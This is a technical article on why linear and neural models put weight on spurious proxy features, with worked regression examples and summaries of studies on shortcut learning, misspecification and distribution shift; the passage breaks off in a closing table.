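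This formula supports the claim that a poor fit encourages reliance on proxies. With $A$, $B$ and $V$ fixed, a larger training error means more misplaced weight, and a training error of zero means none. But $A$ is zero if the remaining error is pure noise. And if the proxy is nearly a copy of the omitted feature, $B$ is close to 1 and even a small error can come with a large shift.

### A missing curve

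A model can include the right feature and still put its weight on a proxy. Suppose $x$ follows a standard normal distribution and the outcome is $y = x^2$. A second feature is $s = x^2 + \text{noise}$, where the noise has mean 0 and variance 2. For example, $x$ could be a patient's temperature relative to normal, $y$ the severity of the illness, and $s$ an index of how much testing the doctors ordered. Illness is severe when the temperature is far from normal in either direction, and doctors order more tests for such patients.

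The outcome has variance 2. It is uncorrelated with $x$, because each positive value of $x$ has a matching negative value with the same outcome. The variance of $s$ is 2 + 2 = 4 and its covariance with the outcome is 2, so its least-squares weight is 2/4 = 0.5.

| Features in the model | Weight of $x$ | Weight of $x^2$ | Weight of $s$ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| $x$ and $s$ | 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
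| $x$, $x^2$ and $s$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Temperature completely determines severity, but its weight is zero in the model with $x$ and $s$. For a patient with a temperature of 2 and a testing index of 4, the true severity is 4 and the prediction is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. The average prediction is 1, so the centred contributions are 0 for temperature and +1.5 for testing. These contributions describe the model correctly, but a doctor could easily conclude that temperature is irrelevant from them.

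Now suppose another hospital orders tests on a schedule unrelated to temperature, so that $s$ is independent of $x$ but keeps its mean and variance. The prediction error then has a variance of

$$\text{Var}(x^2) + 0.5^2 \cdot \text{Var}(s) = 2 + 0.25 \cdot 4 = 3$$

The model's mean squared error was 1 on the training data. At the second hospital, it does worse than always predicting the average, which would give an error of 2. If $x^2$ were among the features, the change in testing would not affect the predictions.

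Cochran's formula covers this case too, with $x^2$ as the omitted feature. Similarly, if the outcome depends on an interaction (the product of two features), a proxy for that product can receive the weight.

### A noisy measurement

Suppose the outcome equals $x$, which has a variance of 1, but nobody can observe $x$ directly. The data contain a measurement $m$, which is $x$ plus noise with a variance of 1, and a proxy $s$, which is $x$ plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5. Least squares requires the weighted sum to have the same covariance with each feature as the outcome has:

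$$2w_m + w_s = 1, \qquad w_m + 1.5w_s = 1$$

The solution is $w_m = 1/4$ and $w_s = 1/2$, with an R² of 0.75. The weights are inversely proportional to the noise variances, so the proxy $s$ gets twice the weight of the real measurement $m$. The proxy also ranks first after standardising, with a weight of 0.61 compared with 0.35 for $m$. If the data included $x$ itself, both $m$ and $s$ would have a weight of zero.

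If the proxy becomes independent of $x$ but keeps the same mean and variance, the mean squared error rises from 0.25 to 1, which is no better than always predicting the average. A model that uses only the noisy measurement would have an error of 0.5 before and after the change.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) examines how often this misleads researchers. In its main example, swimming pool deaths and ice cream sales rise together because both increase with temperature. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated 120 days, with temperature recorded only as a rating of how hot it felt. The ratings had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of their variation came from the actual temperature.

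The correlation between ice cream sales and deaths was 0.49. Holding the ratings fixed reduced it only to 0.33, while holding the actual temperature fixed reduced it to −0.02. In 92% of 10,000 simulation runs, ice cream sales appeared to be independently linked to deaths after accounting for the ratings.

More data makes the mistake more common. The next table gives the probability that a feature with no link of its own to the outcome appears statistically significant, in a test that should make this error only 5% of the time. The second column is the correlation of the true control variable with both the feature and the outcome.

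| Records | Correlation | Error rate, reliability 0.4 | Error rate, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The misplaced weight is a stable property of the data, so a larger sample only makes it easier to detect. The error rate is usually highest at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, because very unreliable features hardly correlate with anything, and a very reliable control variable leaves little for the proxy to explain.

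Westfall and Yarkoni found a similar pattern in real data. In a sample of 604 people who had taken two personality questionnaires, they predicted 60 kinds of behaviour from both questionnaires' scores for the same trait. Three traits, including extraversion, are supposed to be essentially the same in both. In ordinary regressions, the two scores for these traits still appeared to contribute separately to many behaviours. This almost never happened in models that treated the scores as noisy measurements of underlying traits.

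These weights are wrong as evidence about causes or traits, but they may still be useful for prediction. On new days from the same summer, someone who otherwise had only the heat ratings would forecast deaths better by also using ice cream sales. Sales would become a misleading predictor if, for example, the shops halved their prices on cool days.

### A penalty or an early stop

A penalty can misplace weight even when the data contain the right feature, measured perfectly, and the relationship is a straight line. Suppose $y = x$, and an irrelevant feature $s$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x$. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Least squares gives weights of 1 and 0. Ridge regression with a penalty of $\alpha$ gives

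$$w_x = \frac{\alpha + 0.36}{(1+\alpha)^2 - 0.64}, \qquad w_s = \frac{0.8\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2 - 0.64}$$

where the penalty is on the same scale as before, with the squared errors averaged. Ridge penalises squared weights, so two moderate weights cost less than one large one. When two features are correlated, it can keep much of the fit at a lower cost by sharing the weight between them.

Stopping training early has a similar effect. Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts each one in proportion to its feature's covariance with the current errors. At first, the errors equal the outcome, so the covariances are 1 for $x$ and 0.8 for $s$. With a step size of 0.5, the weights after one step are 0.5 and 0.4. Later steps move the weight from $s$ to $x$ slowly because the two features are so similar.

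| Method | Weight of $x$ | Weight of $s$ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Ridge, penalty 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Ridge, penalty 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gradient descent, 1 step | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Gradient descent, 10 steps | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Gradient descent, 50 steps | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Lasso, with $x$ shrunk to 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.64 |

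As the ridge penalty grows, the weight of $s$ rises to 0.25 at a penalty of 0.6 and then falls, but its ratio to the weight of $x$ keeps rising towards 0.8. A high R² does not rule out the problem, since the single step of gradient descent reaches an R² of 0.91 with almost half the total weight on the irrelevant feature.

Unlike ridge and early stopping, the lasso gives the irrelevant feature $s$ a weight of exactly zero as long as it gives $x$ any weight, because $s$ is less correlated with the remaining error than $x$ is. When the lasso and ridge both give $x$ a weight of 0.40, the lasso fits worse but still gives $s$ no weight. The weight on $s$ therefore comes from how ridge and early stopping shrink the weights, not from the poor fit alone.

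If $s$ loses its correlation with $x$, the error of the ridge model with a penalty of 1 rises from 0.18 to 0.41. The failure is smaller than with the missing curve because the model still puts most of its weight on the right feature.

### The best straight line depends on the cases

When the true relationship is curved, least squares still has a well-defined target. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, call it the best linear approximation, the weighted sum with the smallest expected squared error over the whole population. It splits the outcome into three parts:

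$$y = \underbrace{b + \sum_j w_jx_j}_{\text{best linear approximation}} + \underbrace{\Big(E[y|x] - b - \sum_j w_jx_j\Big)}_{\text{nonlinearity}} + \underbrace{\big(y - E[y|x]\big)}_{\text{noise}}$$

The nonlinearity is uncorrelated with every feature but not independent of them. The weights therefore change with the distribution of the features if $E[y|x]$ is nonlinear, but not if it is linear. Buja and colleagues credit much of the theory to the economist Halbert White, who published it in 1980.

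*Linear Model and Extensions* illustrates this with $y = x^2$ plus noise. The best line has a slope of 0 if the values of $x$ are spread evenly from −1 to 1, +1 if they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and −1 if they are spread evenly from −1 to 0, even though the relationship between $x$ and $y$ is the same in all three samples.

The choice of cases also affects how much weight a proxy gets. Leave out the noise in the outcome and add the proxy $s = x^2 + \text{noise}$, with noise of the same variance as $x^2$. The correlation between $s$ and the outcome is then 0.71 in every sample, but the weights are very different:

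| Range of $x$ | Weight of $x$ alone | R² of $x$ alone | Weight of $x$ with $s$ | Weight of $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 to 1 | +1 | 0.94 | +0.94 | 0.06 |
| −1 to 0 | −1 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 0.06 |

When the sample covers half the range, a straight line is close to the curve and leaves little for the proxy to explain. Extending the sample to the full range worsens the linear fit and makes the proxy's weight more than eight times as large. This is probably the cleanest example of a worse fit leading to more reliance on a proxy, because the proxy and its link to the outcome stay the same.

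An interaction can even reverse a sign. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, simulated the outcome

$$y = x_1^2 + x_2 - 5x_1x_2 + \text{noise}$$

and found that a linear model had a high error on both training and test data and misrepresented the features' effects. If the features are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best linear weight of $x_2$ is 1 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.5. If they are spread evenly from −1 to 1, it is +1.

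Two studies can therefore report different weights for the same features without contradicting each other. Buja and colleagues add that these differences are easy to see with one feature but almost impossible to diagnose with many, particularly if each study describes its features only one at a time. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a model as misspecified if its fitted weights depend on the distribution of the features. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) warns that ignoring this distribution is dangerous when the model is wrong.

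The weights also vary between random samples when the outcome has no noise, because each sample covers the curve slightly differently. The usual standard errors do not account for this. Buja and colleagues compared them with White's alternative, which remains valid in large samples, in a regression of homelessness on the characteristics of 505 areas of Los Angeles. The weight on the percentage of industrial property was 0.91, and its standard error rose from 0.32 to 0.59 with White's method, which took the weight from clearly significant to not significant. Other standard errors fell, so the usual formula can err in either direction.

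White's standard errors accurately measure how precisely the data determine the best linear approximation. They don't make that approximation any closer to the truth, so a proxy's weight can be precisely estimated and still be misplaced.

### When a poor fit misplaces no weight

Noise in the outcome lowers R² without moving any weight to a proxy. Suppose $y = x + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 9 and is unrelated to any feature, and $s$ again has a correlation of 0.8 with $x$. R² is only 0.1, but the best weights are still 1 on $x$ and 0 on $s$. In the formula for the misplaced weight, $E$ is large but $A$ is zero.

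In a small sample, $s$ can still get a sizeable weight by chance. With 100 records, the standard error of its weight is 0.5, so a weight of 0.4 or −0.4 would not be unusual. With 10,000 records, the standard error is 0.05. Chance weights average zero across samples and shrink as the data grow, unlike the weights caused by the other faults.

A feature that is uncorrelated with an omitted feature cannot substitute for it. In Cochran's formula, $d_j$ is zero for a feature that does not help predict the omitted one. If $y = x^2$ and every other feature is independent of $x$, R² is zero, which is the worst fit a least-squares model can have. All the weights are also zero, so the model uses none of the features.

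A proxy's weight is also harmless if the proxy stays correlated with what it stands in for wherever people use the model, as the number of rooms does in most towns.

### When a better fit brings more reliance

Using a spurious feature lowers the training error, which is why least squares gives it a weight in the first place. In the example with the missing curve, adding $s$ raised R² from 0 to 0.5. A more accurate proxy would have raised it further and made the model more fragile:

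| Variance of the noise in $s$ | Weight of $s$ | Training R² | Training error | Error after the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 3.98 |

The weight of the proxy is $w = 2/(2+v)$, where $v$ is the variance of its noise. The training error is $2(1-w)$ and the error after the link fails is $2(1+w)$, so increasing $w$ lowers the training error and raises the later error by the same amount. Across these three models, those that fit better rely more on the spurious feature, which is the opposite of the claim.

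The two patterns are compatible. Within one dataset, adding the missing nonlinear term improves the fit and removes the weight on the proxy. When different datasets are compared, a good fit on one of them may only mean that its proxy closely tracks the missing term.

Even within one dataset, adding only some of the missing features can increase the size of a spurious feature's weight. Suppose $y = u_1 - u_2$ and $s = u_1 + u_2 + \text{noise}$, where $u_1$, $u_2$ and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1. If $s$ is the only feature, its weight is 0 because its correlation with $y$ through $u_1$ cancels its correlation through $u_2$. Adding $u_1$ raises R² from 0 to 0.75, but $s$ now stands in for the missing $u_2$ and gets a weight of −0.5. The weight returns to 0 when $u_2$ is also added.

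A rigid model may also be safer because it cannot express an unstable pattern. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, prove this for a simple case. The outcome has a linear part that is the same in both settings and a curved part that changes, while the distribution of the features stays the same. Suppose the curved part keeps its shape but shrinks to a fraction $a$ of its training size. In multiples of the original curve's average squared size, the extra errors in the new setting are

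$$a^2 \text{ for the linear model}, \qquad (1-a)^2 \text{ for the flexible model}$$

If $a$ is 0.4, these are 0.16 and 0.36, so the linear model predicts better even though it fitted the training data worse. The flexible model predicts better when $a$ is above 0.5.

Lin and colleagues attribute such unstable curves to an omitted feature. If an unrecorded factor affects the outcome, the best prediction from the recorded features includes the best estimate of that factor those features allow. A flexible model can exploit a complicated link between the recorded features and the missing factor, but that link may not exist at another hospital. Lin and colleagues add that poor fit is not valuable in itself, that leaving out a stable curve is just underfitting, and that a linear model offers no protection if the unstable link is linear.

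### Checking for misplaced weight

The simplest check for a missing curve is to plot the residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions, against each feature. In the example with temperature and testing, the average residual at each value of $x$ is $0.5(x^2 - 1)$. It is −0.5 at a normal temperature ($x = 0$), 0 at $x = \pm1$ and +1.5 at $x = \pm2$, which makes a clear U shape. The correlation between the residuals and $x$ would not reveal the curve, because least squares always makes that correlation zero.

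When a model has many features, *Linear Model and Extensions* suggests plotting the residuals against the predictions instead. Buja and colleagues warn that the residuals of such a model tend to be distributed as the model assumes, whatever the true errors are like, so satisfactory plots may hide a misspecified model.

If a plot suggests a curve, the next step is to add squared features or products of features and refit. The weight of a suspected proxy is then as important to check as R². In the example, adding $x^2$ takes the weight of $s$ from 0.5 to 0, which is good evidence that $s$ was standing in for the curve. Another way to check for a curve is to fit the model separately to low and high values of a feature. If the relationship is linear, the weights should not change much between the two fits.

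These repairs work less well on noisy features. Suppose the analyst has only a measurement of temperature in which half the variation is noise. Adding its square reduces the weight of $s$ only from 0.50 to 0.43, and R² rises from 0.50 to 0.57. Lin and colleagues explain that when the variables are normally distributed and the measurement has a correlation of $r$ with the true value, noise multiplies the linear part of a relationship by $r$, the squared part by $r^2$ and the cubic part by $r^3$. With a correlation of 0.7, these factors are 0.70, 0.49 and 0.34, so noise weakens the curved parts more than the linear part.

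An analyst can also compare the linear model with more flexible ones on held-out records. Molnar and colleagues recommend starting with a linear model and moving gradually to additive models, which replace each straight line with a smooth curve, and then to models with interactions. They would accept a more complex model only if the improvement is large enough to matter.

The checks do not detect every fault:

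| Fault | Residual plots | Flexible model of the same features | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted feature | Often flat | Often no better | Record the feature |
| Missing curve | Curved | Better | Add the curve |
| Noisy measurement | Often flat | Often no better | Measure better or model the noise |
| Ridge penalty | Sloping | Better, but so is an unpenalised linear model | Reduce the penalty |

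In the example with two noisy measurements, the proxy has a weight of 1/2 and the real measurement has a weight of 1/4. If all the variables are normally distributed, these weights give the best possible prediction from those features, so every residual plot is flat and no flexible model can do better. A researcher who finds that a flexible model predicts no better can therefore rule out underfitting, as far as that model can detect it, but not misplaced weight.

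When measurements are noisy, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend models that explicitly include the measurement error. These models need either several measurements of the same quantity or an assumption about the reliability of a single measurement. If the reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni suggest repeating the analysis over a range of plausible values to see whether the conclusion changes.

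A random split cannot show whether a link holds elsewhere, so Lin and colleagues propose holding out whole hospitals, regions or periods, and checking at each step from a simple model to a complex one whether the improvement carries over. In the temperature example, records from the hospital with the fixed testing schedule would expose the problem, because the model with $x$ and $s$ would have an error of 3 there, while the model with the curve would still have an error of 0.

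## Experiments on fit and reliance on spurious features

Researchers test whether worse-fitting models rely more on spurious features by training different models on the same data and testing them on exceptions, the cases where the spurious link fails. A large gap between a model's accuracy on exceptions and on cases that follow the link is better evidence of reliance than a high error on exceptions alone, because a weak model makes mistakes on both kinds of cases.

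### Linear models on curved data

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) took the features of real people from NHANES I, an American health survey, and simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. When the simulated relationship was curved, a linear model put much of its weight on other features related to age and body mass index. Its test accuracy was slightly higher than that of a linear model given only age and body mass index. Gradient boosted trees, which XGBoost builds, used only age and body mass index no matter how curved the relationship was.

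*Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science* compared logistic regression with XGBoost and found a similar result. Only the logistic model gave an irrelevant variable more weight as the data became less linear.

Both results support the claim for linear models that fail to capture a curved relationship. The models gave weight to features that did not generate the outcome, but they were not tested in a setting where the misleading correlations had disappeared.

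### Small language models

In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) compared two neural networks, TinyBERT (4 million parameters) and BERT-base (110 million), on natural language inference. They trained both on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence usually follows from the first if the two share many words. They then tested both on HANS, where the paired sentences also share many words but the second follows from the first only half the time.

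| Test examples | TinyBERT | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 66.9% | 84.5% |
| HANS pairs where the second sentence follows | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| HANS pairs where it does not follow | 0.4% | 26.7% |

TinyBERT answered "follows" for almost every HANS pair. BERT-base also relied heavily on shared words, but less than TinyBERT did. The comparison supports the claim, although the two networks differ in other ways besides how well they fit the training data.

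Sanh and colleagues also examined 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence, and 86% of these errors matched one of two known shortcuts. In 43% of the examples, TinyBERT predicted "contradiction" and the second sentence contained a negation. In another 43%, it predicted "follows" and the sentences shared at least five words.

In a further test, they gave 20,000 training examples a prefix that usually revealed the correct label. When the prefix was right 90% of the time, TinyBERT's accuracy on test examples fell to 0%. The paper describes the test prefixes as random, but a model that followed random prefixes would be right about a third of the time. The 0% accuracy suggests that the test prefixes always named a wrong label.

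### Easy features come first

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested whether a spurious feature does harm only if it is easy to learn. They assigned each handwritten digit a colour and used it in 99% of that digit's training images. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the colour. A second dataset paired everyday objects with types of image corruption in the same way. The test images had no such correlations.

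| Task | Spurious feature | Accuracy after biased training | Accuracy after unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Name the digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Name the corruption | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Name the object | Corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |

Colour and digit predicted each other about equally well, but the correlation harmed only the network trained to identify digits. Nam and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature harms a network only if it is easier to learn than the intended one.

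They also found that the training error quickly fell to nearly zero on images with the usual colour. On the exceptions, it rose at first and began to fall only after the network had fitted the other images. If training stops early, the network will therefore fit the exceptions badly because it relies on colour.

Further training reduces the error on those exceptions, but the network may still use colour elsewhere. The 50.3% accuracy is for a network that had finished training. Accuracy was higher with more exceptions in the training data, rising from 35.3% when they made up 0.5% of the images to 77.6% when they made up 5%.

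### Finding exceptions through a poor model's errors

A model that relies on a shortcut gets examples wrong where the shortcut fails, so its errors can help identify which examples to emphasize when training a second model. This is useful when nobody has labelled those examples.

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a simple version of this idea. They train a network for a limited number of passes through the data, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second network on the data with extra copies of those examples added.

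One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains waterbirds mostly on water backgrounds and landbirds mostly on land. Another, CelebA, contains photos of celebrities in which blond hair is rare among men. MultiNLI is another name for MNLI, and CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not. For each dataset, the table follows the group on which ordinary training did worst, such as waterbirds on land:

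| Dataset | Group's share of the training data | Group's share of the errors | Share of the group among the errors | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% | 47.2% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% | 57.4% | 69.3% |

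The last two columns are accuracies on test data. The first network's errors included most of each group, but also many other examples. Waterbirds on water were 2.4 times as common among the errors as in the training data, even though the background matched the bird. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the dataset. When they left these images out of the error set, accuracy on the worst group fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the gain came from correcting the imbalance between the two labels.

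The method worked best on Waterbirds when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse with much less or much more training. A network that fits every training example leaves no errors for the method to collect, even if it still relies on the background. The method therefore shows that a briefly trained network relies on the background, but it doesn't show that longer training would remove that reliance.

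The researchers still needed group labels for a smaller validation set, which they used to choose settings such as the number of passes. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 62.5%.

Nam and colleagues train two networks at the same time. They encourage the first to follow the shortcut by emphasising examples it already finds easy. The second network gives each example the weight

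$$\frac{L_1}{L_1 + L_2}$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the losses of the first and second networks on that example. A loss is the error measure that training reduces. If the losses are 3 and 1, the weight is 0.75, but if they are 0.1 and 1, it is only 0.09. With 1% exceptions, this raised accuracy on the coloured digits from 50.3% to 74.0%.

Sanh and colleagues instead add the outputs of a weak model and a main model during training. In a yes-or-no task, let $w$ and $m$ be their log odds for the correct answer. The example then pushes $m$ upwards with a strength of

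$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m+w)}}$$

If $m$ is 0, the strength is 0.95 when the weak model is confidently wrong ($w = -3$) and 0.05 when it is confidently right ($w = 3$). The main model therefore learns mostly from the examples that the weak model gets wrong. After training, the researchers use the main model alone.

With TinyBERT as the weak model, BERT-base's accuracy on the HANS pairs that break the shortcut rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. With a larger weak model of 41.4 million parameters, BERT-base's accuracy was 97% on the pairs that break the shortcut, 3% on those that follow it, and 28% on ordinary pairs. It now answered "does not follow" for nearly every pair with many shared words, reversing the original shortcut.

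### Larger models that rely on the shortcut more

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found cases in which a better fit increased reliance on spurious features. They trained models of different sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds and measured each model's error on the group where it was highest. They used neural networks for CelebA and, for Waterbirds, logistic regression on up to 10,000 features made by randomly combining the outputs of a fixed neural network.

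| Data and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large networks | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models with a perfect fit | 0% | 42.4% or more |

The larger models had lower average test errors, so someone looking only at the average would have preferred them.

Sagawa and colleagues reweighted the training data so that each group counted equally. This gives mistakes on exceptions more weight, and a small model can avoid them only by using features that work in every group. A large model can instead memorise the exceptions by fitting them through random details that do not help with new cases, and use the shortcut for everything else. Without reweighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so the experiment does not show that a better fit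 increases reliance on the shortcut under ordinary training.

They suggest that large models tend to learn whichever solution requires memorising fewer cases. A rough count from the settings of their simulation, which has 3,000 training cases, 10% of them exceptions, illustrates this. A model that used only the noisy core features would get the label wrong in about 16% of cases, so it would need to memorise about 480. A model that used only the spurious features, which are almost noise-free, would need to memorise just the 300 exceptions. In the simulation, large models had a worst-group error of around 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model.

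When half of the cases were exceptions, a model that used the spurious features would have to memorise 1,500 cases, far more than one that used the core features. In that setting, the large models had a lower worst-group error than all the small ones. Larger models also did better when the spurious features were noisy enough.

The paper proves a version of this result for linear classifiers with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. If fewer than one case in 2,000 is an exception and the spurious feature is precise enough, adding enough noise features raises the worst-group error to at least two thirds. In a similar setting with no noise features and unlimited data, the worst-group error is below one quarter.

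Discarding common cases until all groups are the same size removes the advantage of memorising exceptions. On CelebA, this left only 3.4% of the training data, but a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

### Linear classifiers on easy tasks

A linear classifier can give weight to spurious features even when a core feature determines the label perfectly and a straight boundary separates the two classes. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) identify two reasons for this in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

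One reason concerns the size of the weights. If a straight boundary can separate the training cases, logistic regression trained for long enough approaches the max-margin classifier. Up to scale, this is the classifier with the smallest weights whose sum has the right sign and a size of at least 1 for every training case. A small invented dataset, with labels of +1 and −1, shows how it can use a spurious feature:

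| Training cases | Core feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.5 × label | 1 × label |
| Exceptions | 2 × label | −1 × label |

With only the core feature, the smallest possible weight is 2. With both features, the best weights are 0.8 on the core feature and 0.6 on the spurious one, so the sum of squared weights falls from 4 to 1. Both classifiers fit the training data perfectly. But if the spurious feature changes sign in a common case with a label of +1, the output of the classifier that uses both features becomes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2, and its prediction is wrong.

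The example works because the exceptions are easier to classify by the core feature than the common cases are. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that this happens naturally when exceptions are rare, since a small group is less likely to include difficult cases. They found that separating more images of handwritten digits required larger weights. When they added a spurious feature and reversed its link to the label at test time, accuracy fell more if the link had been stronger in training.

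The other reason is that training stops before it reaches the max-margin classifier. Suppose the core feature always equals the label, and the spurious feature equals it in 90% of cases and has the opposite sign in the rest. The max-margin classifier gives the spurious feature no weight. But gradient descent starts by raising the spurious weight 0.8 times as fast as the core weight, because 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With the exponential loss, $e^{-\text{label} \times \text{sum}}$, and very small steps, the weights after training time $t$ are

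$$w_{\text{core}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln(1 + 1.8t) + \ln(1 + 0.2t)\big], \qquad w_{\text{spurious}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln(1 + 1.8t) - \ln(1 + 0.2t)\big]$$

| Training time | Core weight | Spurious weight | Ratio | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 | 0.0001 |

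Reliance on the spurious feature falls as training loss falls, as the claim predicts. But it falls very slowly, and training accuracy doesn't track the change because it stays at 100% throughout. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$ in a wider class of easy tasks, and more slowly if the spurious correlation is stronger.

They found a similar effect in neural networks. They started with equal numbers of common cases and exceptions, then duplicated the common cases until there were ten for every exception. Duplicating examples this way does not change the max-margin classifier, but networks trained on the unbalanced data were more sensitive to changes in the spurious feature.

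### When removing a spurious feature raises the error

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, studied linear regression with fewer records than features. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and they chose the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

In their simplest example, the outcome is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training record has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without $s$, the model puts a weight of 2 on $z_1$ and ignores $z_2$. With $s$, it puts a weight of 1 on each of $z_1$ and $s$, because two small weights cost less than one large one. Its prediction is

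$$z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

If $\alpha$ is 2, the model with $s$ is correct for every new case, and removing $s$ makes it worse. If $\alpha$ is −2, removing $s$ makes it better. The training error is zero with or without $s$, so we can't use it to choose between the two models.

Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. In a similar example with two spurious features, each has a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1.

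Khani and Liang also tested removing spurious features on real data. They trained a logistic regression to detect toxic comments from 500 labelled examples that mentioned identity terms such as "gay". Hiding these terms lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. But when they changed the identity term in each test comment to whichever one was worst for the model, the original model's accuracy fell to 74.9%, while the model with the terms hidden stayed at 89.0%. Some of the small loss in ordinary accuracy may reflect biased labels, since they found that annotators had marked harmless comments about gay people as toxic.

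A neural network that predicted whether celebrities were wearing lipstick showed a similar trade-off. Removing information about earrings lowered its average accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5% but raised its accuracy for people wearing earrings but no lipstick from 33.3% to 59.1%.

### Overfitting and importance on held-out data

An overfitted model can also give weight to features that do not help it predict new cases. Molnar and colleagues trained XGBoost to predict a random number from 20 features that were also random numbers. The best prediction is always the average, but the model overfitted the small training set and used many of the features. These features had mean absolute Shapley values clearly above zero, even though shuffling any of the features did not noticeably raise the error on test data.

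These results are consistent because Shapley values measure how much the model uses a feature, while shuffling on test data measures how much the feature helps it predict. A linear example shows what held-out data can and cannot detect. Suppose a feature and an outcome both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 in the training data, so the weight is 0.3. The correlation may be due to chance, or to a link that holds only where the data come from:

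| Cause of the correlation | Data used to measure importance | Squared error | Error after shuffling | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Training data | 0.91 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| Chance | New data, same source | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
| Link at this source | New data, same source | 0.91 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| Link at this source | Another source, link reversed | 1.27 | 1.09 | −0.18 |

Measuring feature importance on held-out data exposes chance correlations, but it exposes correlations specific to the source of the training data only if the held-out data come from a different source.

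Molnar and colleagues also compared feature effects in three models, using the simulation that included a curve and an interaction. The underfitted linear model's effect curves were straight lines. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a low training error but a much higher test error, and its curves were jagged, especially at the ends. A support vector machine, another flexible method, had low training and test errors, and its curves were closest to the true ones.

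Underfitting and overfitting therefore distort explanations in different ways, and more data mainly helps with overfitting. The jagged parts of the forest's curves will differ between samples, while a linear model will miss the same curve in every large sample.

*Why is the prediction wrong?* (Zhou, Blanchart and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for diagnosing individual errors in models that do badly on both training and test data. Some errors occur because the model is too weak, and others because cases with different labels have similar features. To distinguish these causes, the method uses the labels of nearby training cases and how well the model predicts them. Its diagnosis was correct more than 80% of the time on several datasets. The method does not test whether a weak model has relied on a spurious feature.

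### Conditions that decide the direction

Whether a better fit reduces reliance on a spurious feature depends on how the improvement comes about:

| Change that improves the fit | Effect on reliance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a linear model with one that can express the curve | Falls | *Explainable AI for Trees* |
| Training for longer when a core feature determines the label | Falls slowly | Nagarajan and colleagues |
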